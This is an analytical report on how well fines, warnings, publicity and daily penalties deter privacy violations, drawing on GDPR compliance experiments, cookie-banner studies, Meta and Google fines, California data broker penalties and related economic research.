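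They took 4,754 of these sites, run by 4,594 owners, and randomly assigned each owner to a control group or to one of 18 kinds of message. The messages came by letter or email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. They described the fault as a privacy problem, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could bring a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover. The owners did not know that they were in an experiment, and software checked every site four times a day to see whether they had fixed the fault.

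After about five weeks, 7.0% of owners in the control group had fixed the problem, compared with 30.4% of those who read about privacy, 43.4% of those who read about the GDPR and 49.9% of those who also read about the fine. Hearing about the problem added about 23 percentage points, mentioning the law added another 13, and mentioning the fine added 6.5.

The researchers then sent a reminder. After two months, 56.6% of the owners they had contacted had fixed the fault, against 9.2% of the control group. The highest rate, 76.3%, came from letters from the law group that mentioned the fine, and the lowest, 33.9%, from emails from the computer scientists that mentioned only privacy. Because sender, medium and message all differed, the 42-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of fines alone. The results before the reminder, split by sender, are more useful.

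| Sender and medium | Fixed when the message cited the GDPR | Fixed when it also mentioned the fine | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, email | 36.2% | 35.7% | −0.5 |
| Computer science group, email | 37.6% | 39.0% | +1.4 |
| Law group, email | 34.4% | 47.7% | +13.3 |
| Citizen, letter | 49.5% | 51.6% | +2.1 |
| Computer science group, letter | 45.4% | 48.1% | +2.7 |
| Law group, letter | 44.4% | 60.6% | +16.2 |

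Mentioning the fine helped when the message came from lawyers but otherwise made almost no difference. The margin of error is about 8 points for each email figure and about 6 for each letter figure, so the four small differences could easily be zero. The groups are small and the researchers did not test this pattern separately, but it appears in both the letters and the emails, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

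Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients consider whether the sender can impose consequences and plausibly will. The law group could not fine anyone, but German law lets a firm's competitors send it a formal warning with a bill for their costs, and many website owners worry about such warnings. All owners in the fine groups were told of the same maximum penalty, but those who saw a law group's letterhead probably thought the penalty more likely.

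Many owners did not know about the breach, so the threat of a fine could not have deterred them. In a survey after the experiment, only 12.7% said they had known that the setting was off, and 19.5% had not even known that their site was running Google Analytics. More than a third of the owners who fixed the fault did so by removing Google Analytics. The owners' lack of awareness helps explain why the plain privacy message worked so well.

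The researchers had deliberately chosen a fault that owners had no reason to keep, so a warning would presumably achieve less against a breach that earns money. Seven months after the experiment, about 95% of the sites that had complied still did.

The researchers meant each reminder to repeat the wording of the first message, but by mistake every reminder letter from the law group mentioned the fine. Of the owners who had ignored a first letter that mentioned the fine, 45% fixed the fault after the reminder, compared with 32% of those whose first letter had cited only the GDPR. The reminder was the first letter to tell the second group about the fine, but the researchers suspect that some recipients recognized the letterhead and didn't read on. If so, when a regulator starts gently and mentions a fine only later, firms may have already stopped reading its letters.

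### Mass emails and threatened complaints

Cheaper warnings sent to more websites were far less effective. Utz and colleagues emailed the owners of about 127,000 websites that lacked a privacy policy, set tracking cookies without consent, collected personal data over an unencrypted connection or exposed their source code publicly. Half of the emails also warned of possible fines. Another 32,000 sites served as a control group.

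One week later, 97.6% of the control sites that had been tracking visitors without a consent notice were still doing so, as were 96.7% of the sites whose owners received a plain email and 96.2% of those whose owners received the warning. For every kind of fault, the difference from the control group was under two percentage points. At most 55.5% of the websites received an email, but even among those, the warning about fines made no measurable difference.

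Utz and colleagues contrast their findings with the German experiment, but the two studies' results on fines are more similar than they seem. Utz and colleagues were security researchers who wrote by email. In the German experiment, mentioning the fine in emails from computer scientists added 1.4 points, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

The studies differ on how much a message achieves overall. Maass and colleagues collected addresses by hand, wrote in German and reported a fault that was easy to fix. Utz and colleagues collected addresses automatically, wrote in English to owners across the EU and told them they were running a study. Many of their recipients struggled to tell which cookies needed consent. About one in five of the 74 survey respondents with a privacy problem thought the GDPR did not apply to their website.

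During the study, the number of sites with unlawful cookies fell suddenly because Twitter stopped setting one cookie through the code that other websites embed in their pages, not because of the emails. A regulator that can identify a supplier like this may achieve more by writing to it than by writing to thousands of websites.

In May 2021 the Austrian campaign group noyb wrote to more than 500 companies about unlawful consent banners, as a first step towards filing complaints with national regulators. Utz and colleagues report that the companies had fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days, but that 82% of the companies still had at least one problem. Most had evidently done part of what noyb asked. The response was much stronger than that to the mass emails, and these companies had reason to believe that noyb would file a complaint if they ignored the letter.

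All the companies used banner software from one supplier, OneTrust. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, after noyb had sent a second round of letters. They attribute the rise to noyb's campaign. But France also penalized Google and Meta in the same period, and reject buttons were spreading on other sites too.

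### Cases, guidance and fines across Europe

Dimova and colleagues used two internet archives to reconstruct how 11,364 websites in 30 European countries looked on 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that displayed a banner throughout, the share offering a reject option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The archives missed nearly half of the banners that people could find by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact level. The measure is also lenient, because it counts reject options that visitors could find only by opening a second screen.

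The researchers used noyb's public wiki of data protection decisions to compare compliance in each country to its regulator's activity. The two are only loosely related, as four countries show.

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Total cookie fines | Regulator's guidance published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | none recorded | 2020 |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
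| Slovakia | 42.7% | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |

The size of the fines does not explain how countries rank on compliance. French fines came to about 17 times the Spanish total, yet both countries ended up at the same level of compliance as Slovakia, which has no recorded cookie cases. Of the five countries with the highest compliance in 2024, three (Denmark, Austria and Slovakia) have no recorded cookie fines.

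Across the 23 countries with enough data, compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases and 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance. Cases alone could account for about 18% of the variation in compliance, and guidance alone for about 38%, based on the squares of the correlations. Both correlations are statistically significant, but neither shows what caused the compliance. Countries where people care about privacy may have both more careful website owners and busier regulators. Enforcement could also have a larger effect than the 0.42 correlation suggests if regulators bring more cases where breaches are common.

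In France, by contrast, website owners seem to have ignored guidance from the regulator, the CNIL, until it penalized somebody. The CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in reject buttons after either date. On December 31, 2021, the CNIL penalized Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, about 16% more French websites offered a reject option, and another 22% had added one by September. The guidance may still have helped owners know what to do once they decided to act.

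This is the study's best evidence that a penalty against one firm changed the behavior of others, but it is thin. Only 81 French sites showed a banner throughout the six years, so the 42% in the table is 34 websites. Google announced a redesign of its banner in April 2022, and some site owners may have copied it without thinking about fines. Reject buttons also spread quickly across the rest of Europe in 2022, including in countries where the CNIL has no authority. The French decisions may have caused some of that spread, but if so, the other countries can't serve as a comparison group. One of the study's five authors, Vincent Toubiana, works for the CNIL.

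Dimova and colleagues also conclude that suppliers of banner software did little to improve compliance, because sites with homemade banners improved at about the same time. In 2024, only 55% of banners from Cookiebot, a leading supplier, had a reject option, which means many of its customers were still choosing to do without one. The ICO describes a larger role for suppliers. Both accounts may be right, since the archive data end in September 2024 and penalties in that period usually fell on website owners, whereas the ICO dealt with suppliers directly.

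### Tracking inside and outside the EU

Comparisons with other parts of the world show larger differences, but they make it hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of its enforcement. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries in January 2025. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere made an average of 4.8 connections to tracking companies when visited from Germany or Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made when visited from elsewhere.

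Germany and Spain are also the only two of the ten countries that Yu and colleagues rate as having high enforcement. Since both apply EU law, the study cannot show whether the law or the enforcement reduced the tracking, and the researchers say they can establish only a correlation. Their rating relies partly on 833 fines across the EU, which is a poor measure of how likely a website in either country is to be fined.

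Brazil and South Korea, like the EU, have laws that require consent before tracking. But Brazil's regulator has mostly penalized data breaches, and South Korea's best-known case concerned only Meta. Tracking levels in both countries were closer to those in Canada, where sites may track visitors until they object, than to those in Germany. About 76% of popular South Korean sites connected to at least one tracker, but only 1.8% displayed a banner. A consent law alone evidently doesn't reduce tracking to Germany's level, though these countries differ from Germany in many other ways.

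The companies that run the largest sites seem to have checked, country by country, where the rules matter. Of the 72 sites that showed a banner in exactly two of the ten countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain. The operators of those 68 had set up their software to detect a visitor's location and ask for consent only in those two countries. Small German website owners, by contrast, often didn't know what their own sites were doing.

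Obeying the consent rule reduces tracking less than it may appear to. For *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) visited 743 websites from eight locations. In France, sites with banners contacted an average of 9.3 tracking domains before the visitor clicked anything and 33.9 after the visitor accepted. In Ohio the figures were 48.5 and 56.2. The researchers cite a finding that 72% of people click accept. If that holds in both places, and the count stays at the pre-click level for everyone else, sites would contact an average of about 27 tracking domains per visitor in France and 54 in Ohio. A perfectly enforced consent rule would then leave about half the tracking in place.

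Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, come closer to isolating the law's effect. They followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared changes in tracking at those subject to the GDPR with changes at those that were not. As a hypothetical example, if the first group added two trackers per site after the law took effect and the second added six, the estimated effect would be 2 − 6 = −4 trackers per site. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend the groups share, but it assumes that tracking would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law.

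Tracking grew in both groups, but less at publishers subject to the GDPR, which ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 14.79%. The law had its clearest effect on trackers that collect and share personal data, and little effect on advertising trackers as a whole, the ones that earn publishers money. An earlier version of the research, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (Lukic, Miller and Skiera, 2021), used 718 websites and found a reduction of only 8% to 9%.

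Lukic and colleagues also list three studies by other researchers in which tracking fell just after the GDPR took effect and then rose again. Firms would behave this way if they had expected heavy enforcement and then saw little of it, although the growth of online advertising could produce the same pattern. All of these data end before the French penalties against Google and Meta, and they show a modest response to a new law with large potential fines.

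### How rarely a case ends in a fine

Between 2018 and 2023, only 1.3% of the cases before European data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). If a breach carried that chance of a fine, the fine would have to be about 77 times the gain from the breach to deter a firm that weighs only money. The figure does not measure the chance of a fine for an unlawful cookie banner, because the cases cover every kind of data protection complaint, including some with no merit, and most unlawful banners never lead to a case. For a website that has just received a letter from its regulator, the chance of a penalty is presumably much higher.

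noyb also surveyed data protection professionals. About 67% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines against other organizations would influence their company. If they are right, general deterrence is nearly as strong as specific deterrence, which would fit the environmental research. But these are opinions about what would happen, and noyb, which brings many of the complaints itself, has an interest in more fines.

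Differences in how often regulators impose fines complicate the comparison between countries. Slovakia has no recorded cookie cases, but its regulator imposed fines in 6.84% of all its data protection cases, the highest rate in Europe, so Slovak website owners may have had good reason to take it seriously. In France the rate was only 0.10%. If the penalties against Google and Meta did persuade other French websites to add a reject button, the owners were more likely responding to the size of the fines and who had to pay them than to the odds of being fined themselves.

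## The size of the fine, the firm's gain and the cost of publicity

Critics often call fines on technology firms a cost of doing business, meaning that firms pay them and carry on. Whether this is true of a given fine depends on what the firm gains from the breach. A data broker that fails to register with California saves a fee of a few thousand dollars and risks a fine of up to $73,000 a year. Meta unlawfully used people's data for advertising for more than four years, and its fine came to about 0.1% of its revenue over that time. Bad publicity can cost a firm more than the fine, but share prices provide weaker evidence of this than some researchers suggest.

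### A cheap duty: registering as a data broker

Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, California's Delete Act of 2023 requires them to register with the state by January 31 each year and pay a fee. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which now calls itself CalPrivacy, can fine a broker $200 for each day it is late. As in New York, the fine starts at the deadline and requires no prior order.

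Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* reports that the agency's board voted in 2026 to raise the registration fee from $6,000 to $9,500. At $200 a day, a full year of fines comes to $73,000. If a broker weighs only money, and staying off the register saves it only the fee, it should register when it thinks its chance of being caught is above about 8% at the old fee, or 13% at the new one.

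The agency has charged the daily rate in full. CPPA (2025) alleged that National Public Data, a Florida broker, registered 230 days late, and only after investigators had contacted it. The company did not contest the allegations, and the agency fined it $46,000 (230 days at $200 a day), the legal maximum according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Florida Data Broker Fined $46,000 by California Privacy Watchdog* (2025). The fine was probably one of the company's smaller problems. National Public Data had already suffered one of the largest data breaches of 2024 and filed for bankruptcy, though a court dismissed the filing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Bankrupt But Not Off the Hook*.

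S&P Global, a much larger company, paid $62,600 for going unregistered for 313 days. According to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown*, it had intended to register in January 2025, believed it had, and registered promptly once the agency contacted it. Like many of the German website owners, S&P Global didn't know it was breaking the rules, but the case gives other companies a reason to check that their registration went through.

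More cases followed in 2026. Rutan lists fines of $52,400 for Cybba and $36,400 for SalesIntel Research, equal to 262 and 182 days at $200 a day. LocateSmarter had to pay $116,490, but partly for breaking a second privacy law, according to Willkie's *CalPrivacy fines data broker for violating the State's Privacy Act* (2026). CalPrivacy has also warned brokers, in its *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026), that the daily fine applies while their register entry contains incorrect information.

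It is harder to tell whether the fines made other brokers register. No study appears to have compared registration before and after the first penalties, and a count of registered brokers would have the same problem of null compliance as the search for audits in New York. In the two best-documented cases, the company registered just after the regulator sent it a message, as with the British websites that the ICO contacted. The fine may have made that message effective, but neither company had registered while the charges were building up.

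Registration now also costs brokers more than the fee. Since August 1, 2026, registered brokers have had to check a state platform at least every 45 days and process Californians' deletion requests, according to PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists*. A broker that complies loses some of the data it sells. If deletions would cost a hypothetical broker $500,000 a year in sales, a $73,000 fine for not registering wouldn't persuade it to register, even if the agency were certain to catch it.

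The legislature attached a much larger penalty to the deletion duty, at $200 per request per day. Barnes & Thornburg's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker holding data on 5,000 people who had asked for deletion could owe $45 million after 45 days (5,000 × 45 × $200). It adds that companies that should have registered but did not are also at risk. Because the fine is charged per request, it is roughly tied to the broker's gain.

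### A costly duty: Meta's advertising and data transfers

European regulators can impose far larger sums. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with complete information from 2018 to March 1, 2026, totalling €6.11 billion. The average is €2.28 million, but a few very large fines raise it.

Many of those large fines went to Meta. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) lists four from 2021 and 2022. noyb describes the two from 2023, and Surfshark (2026) gives the amounts of two more from 2024. The Irish data protection regulator imposed all eight, because Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland.

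| Announced | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | €225 million | What WhatsApp told users about their data |
| March 2022 | €17 million | Security measures at Facebook |
| September 2022 | €405 million | Teenagers' data on Instagram |
| November 2022 | €265 million | Data that outsiders had copied from Facebook in bulk |
| January 2023 | €395 million | Use of personal data without a valid legal basis, mainly for advertising |
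| May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Transfers of Europeans' data to the United States |
| September 2024 | €91 million | Passwords stored in readable form |
| December 2024 | €251 million | A security breach in 2018 |

The eight fines add up to about €2.85 billion, or 47% of the total CMS counts. Only the two from 2023 concern practices on which Meta's business depends. Almost all of its revenue comes from advertising targeted with personal data, and it runs its services on a worldwide system that sends data to the United States.

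The advertising case began on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, when noyb filed complaints that Meta was using people's data for advertising without valid consent. The Irish regulator took four and a half years to reach its final decision. Meta reported revenue of roughly $425 billion in that period, and the fine was worth about $425 million. So if the unlawful practice raised Meta's worldwide revenue by more than about 0.1%, the company took in more from it than it was fined.

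Nobody outside Meta knows the true gain, and costs would have taken up part of any extra revenue. But targeted advertising is Meta's main product, so an effect on revenue below 0.1% seems unlikely. The law allowed a fine of up to 4% of annual revenue. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so the maximum would have been $4.7 billion, around eleven times the actual fine. Even the record fine of €1.2 billion for data transfers equaled only about four days' revenue.

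Meta did not immediately do what noyb wanted after either fine. The January 2023 decision also barred it from using personal data for advertising without asking users. Meta first switched to a different legal justification, and only in November 2023 began asking Europeans to accept targeted advertising or pay for a subscription. By then the EU's highest court had ruled against its approach and Norway had imposed a daily fine, so the change can't be credited to the €395 million alone.

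The May 2023 decision ordered Meta to stop the transfers. In July 2023, before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new legal framework for sending data to American companies, which allowed Meta to continue them. Meta therefore made no visible change to the conduct that drew the largest GDPR fine so far. It is also appealing the fine, according to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR*.

### When a small fine makes things worse

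A fine that is too small could increase the behavior it punishes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is the standard evidence. It recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six centers, chosen at random, began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

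| Average late pick-ups per center per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot refute either. The first explanation is that parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Their contract had set no penalty for lateness, so before the fine, a parent who was late too often might have feared that the center would expel the child. The second is that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The price was also reasonable, at about what a babysitter charged for half an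 hour.

The explanation based on kindness doesn't apply easily to companies. A corporation feels no guilt, and its fines are already prices in Becker's formula. But a company's employees have consciences, and a manager who would refuse to break a law might agree to "accept the risk of a fine".

The explanation based on information fits companies better. A firm can read the maximum fine in the law, but it doesn't know how close to it the regulator will go. If the first fine against a large company is a small fraction of the maximum, other companies may conclude that the regulator is lenient and take more risks. This is a plausible reading of Meta's early fines, but there seems to be no study of whether companies respond this way.

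*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) also provides evidence against the day-care result itself. It covers 32 municipal after-school centers in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that a small payment was the worst outcome. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the town might explain part of the drop.

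Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, recreated the Haifa study as an online survey in which people read about a day-care center and predicted how often they would be late. The fine reduced predicted lateness, and people went back to their original answers when it was removed. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment because people may not do what they predict in a survey. But the Haifa result comes from ten centers in one part of one city and a very small fine, so it can't support a general claim that modest fines backfire.

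### What happens to share prices

If investors sell a company's shares on news of a fine, its shareholders may lose far more than the company pays. Researchers measure this loss with an event study. They predict the share's return from the market's return, based on how the two moved together in the past, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return. If a share that normally moves in step with the market falls by 0.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −1.5%.

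Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues report the best-known result on privacy fines in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*. They studied 25 fines from 2019 against listed companies or their subsidiaries. Over the day of the announcement and the next three trading days, the average abnormal return was −0.96%, and 19 of the 25 were negative. The average fine was about €17 million, or 0.15% of the parent company's annual revenue, while the average loss of market value was €1.2 billion. Ford and colleagues conclude that the loss far outweighed the fine in almost all cases.

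The average fall is statistically significant, but the comparison with the fine is fragile because one case makes up about two thirds of the total. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost €19 billion in market value after a fine of €50 million. The calculation also counts increases in market value as losses, though correcting this only lowers the average from €1.2 billion to €1.1 billion. BNP Paribas lost nearly €1 billion in value after a fine of €2,000, which is unlikely to have caused the loss. An ordinary movement of 1% or 2% in a large company's share price, whatever the cause, changes its market value by more than the amount of almost any fine.

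The loss may also have been temporary. Ten trading days after the announcement, the average abnormal return was +0.2%. This estimate is imprecise because other news has more time to move the shares over longer periods. The reported statistics are consistent with a true ten-day effect between about −1.3% and +1.7%, a range that includes both a lasting loss of 1% and no lasting loss.

Méndez-Suárez and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They examined 31 GDPR fines of at least €450,000 from 2020 to 2022, measured abnormal returns from five days before each fine to five days after, and found a statistically significant fall in only three cases. They infer that markets do not punish these breaches.

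But they tested each company separately, and such tests cannot detect a fall of 1%. If a company's shares typically move by 2% a day, then over 11 days they will typically move by 2% × √11, or 6.6%, by chance alone. The 31 returns they report average −2.1%, a larger fall than Ford and colleagues found, but this average is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the median is only −0.6%. The two studies are therefore compatible with the same small average fall.

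Some of the study's dates are also doubtful. It links one of the three significant falls, Amazon's, to a €746 million fine in February 2022, but Amazon had disclosed that fine in July 2021. It also appears to have swapped the dates of WhatsApp's €225 million fine and Meta's €17 million fine.

Larger fines did not reliably bring larger falls in share price. In Ford and colleagues' sample, the German landlord Deutsche Wohnen received the largest fine relative to revenue, at 1%, and its shares rose 3.2% more than predicted. Austrian Post had the next largest, at 0.9%, and its shares rose slightly. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues found no significant relation between the amount of a fine and the abnormal return. They report a 10% rise for Meta around its €405 million fine, though that could easily be chance. Orlando and Pulcini (2025), in *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed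 Firms*, looked at fines above €1 million and also found that reactions differed widely between companies.

A company's share price can rise after a fine even if investors don't approve of the breach, because share prices respond to surprises. If investors expect a fine of €1 billion and the regulator announces €405 million, the shares should go up. For the same reason, an event study may miss losses that occurred earlier, when the investigation became public. A fall in the share price also doesn't show whether managers then changed anything. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues treat the lack of a market reaction as proof that GDPR fines don't deter companies, but they did not measure how any company behaved.

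### Publicity that changed other firms' conduct

Stronger evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety, where inspectors record how firms behave. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a standard rule that its regional offices should issue a press release about violations if the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and the trade press.

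In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. A workplace fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 had probably behaved about equally badly and owed almost the same amount, but only the second was likely to appear in the news. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. Johnson then compared what happened at other workplaces near those fined just above and just below the cutoff.

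After OSHA issued a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the drop at 1.7 violations per inspection. Serious accidents also became less common. According to the published paper, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft estimated 40 or more and described that as conservative, so the figure depends heavily on the method. Either number would matter to OSHA, which together with its state counterparts inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

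This is much better evidence of general deterrence than any study of GDPR fines provides. However, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), workplaces improved only where unions were strong. The most likely reason is that workers with bargaining power used the publicity to demand safer conditions.

Technology firms might respond in the same way if their users, employees or business customers could punish them. Someone who reads that Meta mishandled data may have no other way to reach the same friends, and a rejected job applicant has no bargaining power. Companies that buy software have more because they can switch suppliers. Publicity might therefore work better on firms that sell to other businesses than on large social networks, although nobody seems to have tested this.

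The fine still matters when it is publicized. OSHA's press releases announced penalties, and all the workplaces near the cutoff had been fined. Johnson's draft cites environmental research by Shimshack and Ward, who found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across a state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

### Whether large fines fail too

Some critics argue that even very large fines do not deter repeat offenders. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues point to Meta, which received four fines totaling nearly €1 billion in about 14 months, and conclude that such companies are willing to pay to continue their misconduct. They also find that the more fines a company had received, the less its shares fell. Each additional fine was associated with an abnormal return about 4 percentage points higher.

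Meta's record does not support this argument well. A later breach is evidence that an earlier fine failed only if the breach happened or continued after the fine. The Irish regulator had opened all eight investigations in the table before it announced the first fine in September 2021, and some concerned events in 2018. Most of the eight also involved different duties. This run of fines shows how slowly the regulator works, but is little evidence of how Meta reacts to being fined. The share price result has a similar weakness, because Meta was the only company in the sample with more than two fines, and the study counted all four of them even when measuring the reaction to the first.

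Google is a better test because France's CNIL has penalized it several times over consent. According to noyb, the CNIL fined it €50 million in 2019 for forcing users to accept its privacy terms. The 2021 penalty over its cookie banner came next, and then the redesign. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million for showing ads among people's emails without their consent. It also ordered Google to get valid consent for advertising cookies when people create an account, and set a daily penalty for delay.

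Google evidently changed the design that the CNIL had penalized, but the fines did not make it careful about consent everywhere else, so their specific deterrent effect was narrow. A company trying to keep as much advertising revenue as possible would behave this way, fixing each practice once a regulator had singled it out. So would a company with so many products that its lawyers overlooked some of them.

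Neither company's record can show whether truly large fines fail, because the fines were small for companies of that size. The €325 million fine was about 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. To test the claim, researchers would need cases in which the fine clearly exceeded the gain and the firm repeated the same breach anyway. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues themselves cite laboratory evidence against the claim, from experiments in which people behaved less unethically when the fine was larger or more likely.

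No study appears to compare how companies handled data after a GDPR fine with how similar companies behaved without one. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reviews research up to March 2022, describes the evidence on European data protection law as modest and scattered. The closest studies measure the effect of the law as a whole. One, co-written at the University of East Anglia, found that companies covered by the GDPR invested more in data protection than companies outside it and were less likely to suffer data breaches. That improvement could come from the threat of fines, clearer duties or the requirement to report breaches.

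For *GDPR*, Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2024) surveyed British workers who had stayed with the same employer since before the law took effect. These workers had seen concrete changes in how their companies handled data. The researchers also cite their own earlier finding that fear of meaningful penalties had led companies to take the GDPR seriously. If so, the possibility of a fine of 4% of revenue may have influenced ordinary companies more than the actual fines influenced Meta.

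## Daily and weekly penalties for disobeying an order

Unlike the fines on Meta for misusing data, which punished past conduct, a coercive fine stops when the firm obeys. European authorities have used or threatened such fines against Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft, and all four eventually made changes. But the amounts were mostly trivial for companies of that size, several changes fell short of what the regulator had asked for, and the firms often faced a larger threat in addition to the daily fine.

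### From the order to the bill

The Dutch case against Apple has all the usual parts of a coercive fine. In August 2021 the Netherlands' competition authority, ACM, found that Apple was abusing its dominant position by requiring dating apps in its App Store to use Apple's payment system. It ordered Apple to let these apps use other payment systems and point customers to ways of paying outside the app. Apple had two months to obey, after which it would owe €5 million a week, up to €50 million. A court case delayed the start, and ACM's *Apple has adjusted its policy for dating apps* gives the final deadline as January 15, 2022. From then on, ACM had to decide whether what Apple offered satisfied the order.

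After an order, the regulator knows which firm and what conduct to watch, and customers or competitors who benefit from the order will report anything the firm has left undone. Detection is therefore nearly certain, so the daily or weekly fine f only has to exceed b, the firm's gain from disobeying for that day or week.

A cap on the total penalty weakens the incentive to comply. If the cap is K and the firm holds out for T weeks, it gains b × T and pays the smaller of f × T and K. Under the Dutch penalty of €5 million a week, capped at €50 million, a firm that gains €2 million a week from its breach loses a net €3 million in the first week. The penalty stops growing after ten weeks but the gains continue, so the firm breaks even after K/b = 25 weeks and profits after that. A firm prepared to hold out longer can treat the €50 million as the price of the breach, unless the regulator issues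 a new order.

The Digital Markets Act limits the daily rate but sets no cap on the total. Its charges are less automatic than those under the Dutch order, which made another €5 million due for each missed week. The European Commission first threatens a periodic penalty payment, then has to adopt a further decision before the firm owes anything. In April 2025, it gave Apple and Meta 60 days to comply or face penalties that OPB's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025) calls "unspecified". A firm in that position has to guess the rate and whether the Commission will adopt the further decision.

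A firm can also make a small change and see whether the regulator accepts it. Suppose ignoring an order would earn a firm €4 million a week but bring a weekly fine of €5 million, for a net loss of €1 million. A token change might preserve €3 million of the gain and have an even chance of being accepted. The expected fine would then be €2.5 million, leaving the firm €500,000 ahead each week on average. So even when the regulator is certain to check, a firm that weighs only money may prefer the smallest change that might pass. The dispute then shifts from whether the firm broke the rule to whether its new version counts as obeying.

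### Small daily amounts in France and Norway

In December 2021, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million over their cookie banners, and gave them three months to fix the banners before a daily penalty of €100,000 began, meant to force compliance, according to Taylor Wessing's *Cookies* (2022). That is the most French law lets the CNIL charge per day. It was about 0.02% of a day's revenue in 2021 for Google's parent company and about 0.03% for Facebook's parent, Meta.

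DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* reports that Google promptly said it would change its practices. Google announced its new banner in April 2022, around the time the three months ran out. Dimova and colleagues note that Google changed the banner across the EU, not only in France, where the CNIL has jurisdiction, and that Meta also made similar changes outside France. Neither company is known to have paid any daily penalty under these orders.

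This case doesn't show that €100,000 a day was enough, because the punitive fines were much larger. Google would have had to disobey for 1,500 days, more than four years, to run up €150 million in daily penalties. It could also expect another fine if it did nothing, because the CNIL had fined it €100 million only a year earlier. If Google expected a further €150 million fine a year later, that would equal about €411,000 a day, about four times the daily penalty.

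Hunton's *CNIL fines Big Tech companies 210 million euros for cookie violations* reports that the CNIL based the punitive fines partly on the number of people affected and on the companies' advertising profits. The daily penalty, by contrast, was the same for both companies and matched the one in the CNIL's earlier orders to Google and Amazon. DW's *French watchdog fines Google, Amazon millions* describes those orders, from December 2020, as requiring the companies to change the information in their cookie banners. A year later the CNIL penalized Google over how hard it was to refuse cookies. Google may well have obeyed the first order and still been penalized, because an order compels only the conduct it names.

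In Norway, a daily fine ran for weeks without changing Meta's behavior. On July 14, 2023, the Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta from targeting ads at Norwegians based on their behavior. Meta continued, and from August 14 the authority fined it one million kroner ($97,000) a day, according to The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023). If Meta did not comply, the fine would run until November 3 and total about 81 million kroner, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta faces €89,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads* (2023). Meta challenged the fine, and the Oslo District Court ruled for the authority on September 6, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Datatilsynet investigation into Meta Platforms Instagram and Facebook behavioural advertising practices*.

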